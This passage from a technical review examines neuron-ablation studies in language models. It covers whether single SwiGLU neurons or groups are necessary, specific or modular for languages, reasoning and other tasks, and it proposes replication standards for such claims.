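As a control, they removed the same number of random neurons several times and saw a negligible effect, though they give no figures. This is a weak comparison for LLaVA, because removing five random neurons out of 352,000 would rarely matter. Removing five neurons from just below the top of the list would show whether highly active neurons are critical in general or whether these five are exceptional.

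The five neurons are clearly necessary, but the collapse doesn't show what they do. They might encode general knowledge, or they might keep the residual stream within a range that later layers can handle. Lu and colleagues ranked neurons by average strength, not by how little their activity varies, and used one prompt throughout. We can therefore infer little from their experiment about the many moderately active neurons with a low CV that Zhao and colleagues call universal.

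### Necessary, specific or modular

Extremely active neurons can distort tests of specialisation, since removing them harms every category. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, therefore excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons before looking for specialists in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each remaining neuron, they divided the average absolute gated product in each category by the total over all categories. The resulting share does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the up vector. They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each category and measured how much more damage this did than removing neurons at random.

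For English, Spanish, Chinese and code, removing the selected neurons mainly affected the target category. Loss on that category rose by an average of 1.8 to 3.4, depending on the model, while the average change elsewhere was at most 0.06. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one category.

For four groups of school and university subjects, no neuron reached 60%. Removing a subject's top neurons hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, even though a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that languages have their own neurons because their tokens barely overlap, while questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. Most Flan-v2 tasks are in English, so success with language neurons only weakly supports the claim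 that task-selective neurons are functional specialists.

The experiments support the three conclusions to different degrees.

| Experiment | Necessary? | Specific? | A module? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE neurons, zeroed (Tang and colleagues) | Yes, for fluent text | Partly, since related languages also suffer | Not tested |
| Overlap neurons, mean replacement | For most languages, but English mainly needs its neurons to stay quiet | Yes, though the replacement favours this result | Not tested |
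| Amplified language neurons | Not tested | Partly, since they change the output language but can harm other tasks | Not tested |
| Most active neurons (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Languages and code (Armstrong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since removing code neurons also harms mathematics |
| School and university subjects (Armstrong and colleagues) | Partly | Weakly | No evidence |

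Armstrong and colleagues also found that the neurons selected for different languages hardly overlap. This isn't good evidence for modules, because the score itself keeps the groups apart. A neuron with 60% of its activity in Chinese, for example, can't have more than 40% in Spanish.

The overlap study contains a better hint that language neurons work together. Replacing the 989 neurons that both methods selected in Llama added 0.27 to the loss on their target language, and replacing the 1,983 that only the overlap method selected added 0.30. Replacing both sets at once added 1.20, more than twice the sum. The two sets may work together, or each may partly make up for the loss of the other. A stronger test of whether a language's neurons form a module would keep those neurons, remove as many of the others as possible, and measure how well the model still handles the language.

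## Whether specialisation belongs to single neurons or to groups

LAPE and the overlap method label neurons individually, but researchers tested those labels by removing many neurons together. A successful test shows that the group matters for a language. It supports each neuron's label only if the neurons have measurable effects of their own and those effects add up to the group's effect. In recent experiments, most single neurons had effects too small to measure, though a few had very large effects. Group effects often differed from the sum of the members' effects.

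### Effects below the measurement floor

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed neurons from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a SwiGLU model with 250,880 neurons that writes out its reasoning before answering. Mishra then measured how much the loss increased on the reasoning steps in solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024. Sham changes no larger than rounding errors changed it by about 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small for the experiment to detect.

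A ranking of neurons by such small effects may not be repeatable. To check, one can split the texts into two halves, rank the neurons on each half, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This split-half agreement is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the first half | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
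| Rank on the second half, repeatable | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Rank on the second half, not repeatable | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Mishra found an agreement of 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100, and recommends scoring groups of about 100 neurons or more.

Agreement can rise with group size even if the neurons don't work together at all. Suppose that each neuron has a small true effect, that the effects in a group simply add up, and that every measurement has the same amount of random error. If s is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the errors, the expected agreement for groups of G neurons is about

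Gs / (Gs + 1)

An agreement of 0.06 for single neurons gives an s of 0.064, and the formula then predicts 0.86 for groups of 100. This is fairly close to the measured 0.78, but the formula's prediction of 0.66 for groups of 30 is much too high. The threshold of 100 may therefore depend as much on the precision of the experiment as on the model. Mishra ran the model with 16-bit numbers. Another researcher, Yavuz, switched to 32-bit numbers for a similar experiment because 16-bit results were too coarse for single neurons.

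Averaging over all the reasoning text also hides neurons that matter on only a few tokens. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.1 on one token in a thousand and has no effect elsewhere, its average effect is 0.0001, exactly at the floor. The result is convincing for a typical neuron on typical text, but it does not rule out neurons with large effects on particular tokens.

### Groups whose effects don't add up

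Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a second neuron in a later layer responds to the first by subtracting 3.

| Neurons removed | Score of the right answer | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | |
| First | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | −3 |
| Both | 0 | 2 |

Removing both neurons together causes damage of 2, but the effects of removing each one separately add up to −1, which would mean the model does better without them. The sum is wrong because removing the first neuron also silences the second.

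Mishra found a mismatch of this kind in 50 groups of 100 neurons. The changes in loss from removing each neuron alone added up to a decrease in every group, but removing the whole group at once increased the loss in 45 of them. The group effect was typically about a tenth as large as the sum of the individual effects. Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel.

This conclusion relies on adding up 100 values that are mostly below the measurement floor. Independent random errors would make only about half of the sums negative, but a small error shared by every measurement could produce the whole pattern. If the measured loss of the intact model were too high by 0.00002, a fifth of the floor, each neuron's effect would be too low by the same amount. The sum over 100 neurons would then be too low by 0.002, while the group effect, which is measured only once, would be too low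 by 0.00002. Repeating the experiment with more precise arithmetic would distinguish this error from real interactions.

Redundancy can also make single neurons look unimportant. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that the model uses repeatedly. They estimated which neurons most influenced the next token in each of ten million prompts, then grouped those that were often influential together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 4.99. The divergence was only 0.05 when they kept these six and four others that are influential on a large share of all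 prompts, and removed the rest of the neurons in those layers.

They removed every possible subset of the six neurons from this reduced network. Removing any one neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. The divergence rose to 0.65 when they removed a particular pair, to 2.20 when they also removed a third neuron, and to 4.56 when they removed all six. Anyone testing these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. But in a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

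Such groups explain only part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group was both necessary and sufficient within one or more layers, compared with 3% for a random baseline. These tests left all neurons in the other layers active, so a "sufficient" group can't produce the prediction alone.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons it studied in four small models. In Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about capital cities, a subset's effect almost exactly equalled the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Yavuz chose these neurons partly for their strong individual effects, so they are not typical.

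The other three models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the correct one ("Scar"). In 17 of those 28, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the preference.

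| Experiment | Neurons per group | Group effect compared with the sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning (Mishra) | 100 | About a tenth of the size, usually with the opposite sign |
| Vowels after "an" (Shilov and colleagues) | 6 | Far larger |
| Capital cities (Yavuz) | 12 | Almost equal |
| Two-step questions (Yavuz) | 12 | About 20% smaller |

The measures differ, and KL divergence somewhat exaggerates the second result because it grows more than proportionally with small changes. But the range is wide enough that the effects of single neurons don't reliably predict a group's effect, or the reverse.

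### Reasoning-specific and generally important neurons

Mishra also tested whether some neurons are specific to reasoning, using two rankings. The first ranked neurons by their estimated importance for reasoning text. The second subtracted their importance for matched text without reasoning from that estimate, so that neurons needed for both would rank lower. The table shows how much the loss on reasoning text rose after Mishra removed the top neurons from each ranking.

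| Share of neurons removed | Reasoning-specific | Generally important |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Random groups raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085, so both rankings found neurons that matter, but the supposedly specific ones mattered less for reasoning. The subtraction is harmful for someone deciding which neurons to keep in a smaller model.

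The comparison is much weaker evidence against specialisation because it doesn't measure damage to other text. Suppose removing one neuron does damage of 5 to both reasoning and other text, while removing another does damage of 3 to reasoning and none elsewhere. The first neuron matters more for reasoning, but only the second is specific to it. A ranking designed to find the most important neurons for reasoning should do best on a test that measures only damage to reasoning, whether or not any neurons are specific to reasoning.

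Mishra has better evidence for attention heads. The reasoning-specific ranking of heads differed from the general ranking about as much as reasoning-specific rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other. Subtracting one noisy score from another had left little repeatable signal.

The results for neurons come from one model family and one kind of task, mathematics. The rankings also use attribution, which estimates the effect of removing a neuron from gradients, without actually removing it. In a check on neurons from across the ranking, these estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the effects of ablation, which Mishra considered too low to trust them for individual neurons. Still, a correlation that high would be surprising if every single-neuron effect were noise, so the strongest neurons probably do have measurable effects.

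### Damage within and across domains

Han and colleagues argue that large language models have a modular architecture like the human brain's, with largely separate neurons for language and for each of three kinds of reasoning. They compared which neurons each task relies on, and also tested the effect of removing those neurons. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' values with values from a nearly identical prompt that has a different correct answer.

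| Domain of the selected neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The experiment selects neurons on one task and tests them on another, which is a strength because neurons that respond only to the details of one dataset should fail on the second task. The averages were 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. However, about two thirds of the within-domain pairs involve formal reasoning, including many versions of arithmetic. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the within-domain average to 19.1. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

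Differences in method could reconcile these results with Mishra's. Han and colleagues' method favours neurons that respond differently to the two prompts in a pair, so it excludes many generally important neurons. It also selects far fewer neurons. When they varied the number in Qwen2.5-32B, the damage within a domain was 12.9 times the damage outside it for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 2.6 times for the top 5%. Mishra's smallest group contained 1% of neurons, so any specialised neurons in it would already be mixed with many others.

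The studies conflict on whether reasoning depends mostly on generally important neurons. Mishra thinks it does, but Han and colleagues disrupted formal reasoning with little effect on language or on the other kinds of reasoning. The obvious test is to apply Han and colleagues' method of selecting neurons to Mishra's model and measure the damage on both kinds of text. Han and colleagues also used much larger models than Mishra, so model size could explain the difference.

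### Neurons that recur across examples

A set of neurons can be specific to a task without being used on every example of it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both specificity and consistency of use on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They analysed two kinds of unit separately: single neurons, and larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers). For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

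| Units | Typical share of an example's selected units that recur | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The last column is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus its average loss when another task's circuit is removed. Most of the large components selected for one example are selected in at least half of all examples, but they are about equally important for all tasks. The few neurons that recur are much more specific to particular tasks.

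The low recurrence doesn't contradict Han and colleagues. If 3.9% of a 10% selection recurs, the recurring part is about 0.4% of all neurons, not far from Han and colleagues' 0.1%. A task may depend on a small, stable set of specific neurons plus many others that vary from example to example. A label such as "arithmetic neuron" would then fit the stable set, but that set would explain only part of how the model does arithmetic.

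Recurring neurons can also be irrelevant to the answer. In a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, removing the recurring neurons did not change its accuracy. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the residual stream. Removing the recurring features did not change accuracy either, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name much less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between examples. Averaging gate values over a task could overstate the importance of template neurons for the same reason.

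Two attribution methods can also agree that task-specific neurons exist but disagree about which neurons they are. A second method gave the same contrast between neurons and larger components, but the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.16. Two sets of equal size with that similarity share 28% of their members.

### Compensation by other components

Removing a component often causes later components to change in ways that partly preserve the model's answer. This effect, called self-repair, makes the removed component look less important than it was. In the two-neuron example above, the first neuron contributes 5, but removing it lowers the score by only 2 because the second neuron stops subtracting 3.

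In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this opposition is already present before anything is removed. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two gated neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers measured this by replacing those neurons' values with the ones they took on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Single neurons can therefore have large effects, contrary to a broad reading of Mishra's result.

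They then changed the signal from these core neurons gradually and measured how much other neurons and attention directions contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed

E(λ) = b + γλ

where λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway between the values for the true and the false statement, and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. The constant b is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. If γ is negative, the component works against the core signal, and the researchers call it a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. Removing the core takes away what the counterweights were opposing, so no backup needs to switch on.

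The same formula shows why zero is a poor neutral value. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, and each activation is 1 away from it. Setting the activation to zero puts it 4 below the midpoint, on the false statement's side. λ is then −4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one, which pushes the verdict strongly towards "false" in both cases. Replacing the activation with 4 would remove the difference between the two statements without pushing the verdict either way.

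The evidence covers one task and one answer token, and the relationship is linear only for λ between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues also looked for components whose output weights relate to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

Other experiments confirm that the replacement value can change the conclusion. When Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, the model's preference for the right capital fell by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depends on the neurons' steady output, but there was no sign that they carry information about a particular capital. Damage from zeroing consistent neurons may likewise show only that later layers depend on a constant output.

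Han and colleagues found that replacing the values of physical reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B with values from the alternative prompt lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by 14.9 points, while replacing them with average values lowered it by only 1.8 points. Most of the larger loss therefore came from the misleading values. Both replacements lowered accuracy more within the domain than outside it, so the evidence that these neurons are specific to physical reasoning is stronger than the evidence that the model needs them.

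### Claims and replication for gate profiles

Gate values are easier to measure than causal effects. If a neuron's gate opens more on translation prompts than on summaries, and does so again on new texts, the gate can reasonably be called selective. Claims that the neuron performs translation, or that translation depends on it, are harder to support.

A neuron's activity can be informative even if the model doesn't need that neuron. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a specially designed layer contains units that separate function words such as "the" from content words. Removing one unit changes next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, because training spreads the distinction over many units, but a single unit's activity is still good evidence that the distinction is present. A selective SwiGLU gate could likewise indicate what the model is processing, even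 if closing it has no effect.

Claims about function are safer for groups of neurons than for single neurons, but the group size needs justification, because six neurons can be enough and 100 may not be. Researchers can remove groups of several sizes, compute the split-half agreement for each size, and make claims only at sizes where the results are repeatable.

| Claim | Replication to require |
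|---|---|
| A neuron's gate is selective for translation | The same preference on separate halves of the texts and on a new translation dataset |
| A group contributes to translation | More damage than from groups in the same layers with similar write sizes, using at least two replacement values |
| The group is specific to translation | Much less damage to other tasks, at several group sizes |
| One neuron is necessary | An effect above the measurement floor on the relevant tokens, repeated on new examples |

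The comparison groups for translation should include neurons that are equally active on other tasks, since random neurons are often too weak to be a demanding control. Another useful test is to replace the group's activations with values from other translation prompts. If this does as little damage as in Yavuz's experiment with capitals, the group may support translation in general without carrying information about the sentence being translated.

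Removing random halves of a group of neurons can test whether a label applies throughout the group. If removing any half does some damage, the contribution is spread widely. If damage occurs only when the removed half contains one particular neuron, the group's effect depends on that neuron. If removing the whole group does damage but removing any half does not, the neurons can replace one another, and ranking them individually would miss their joint effect.
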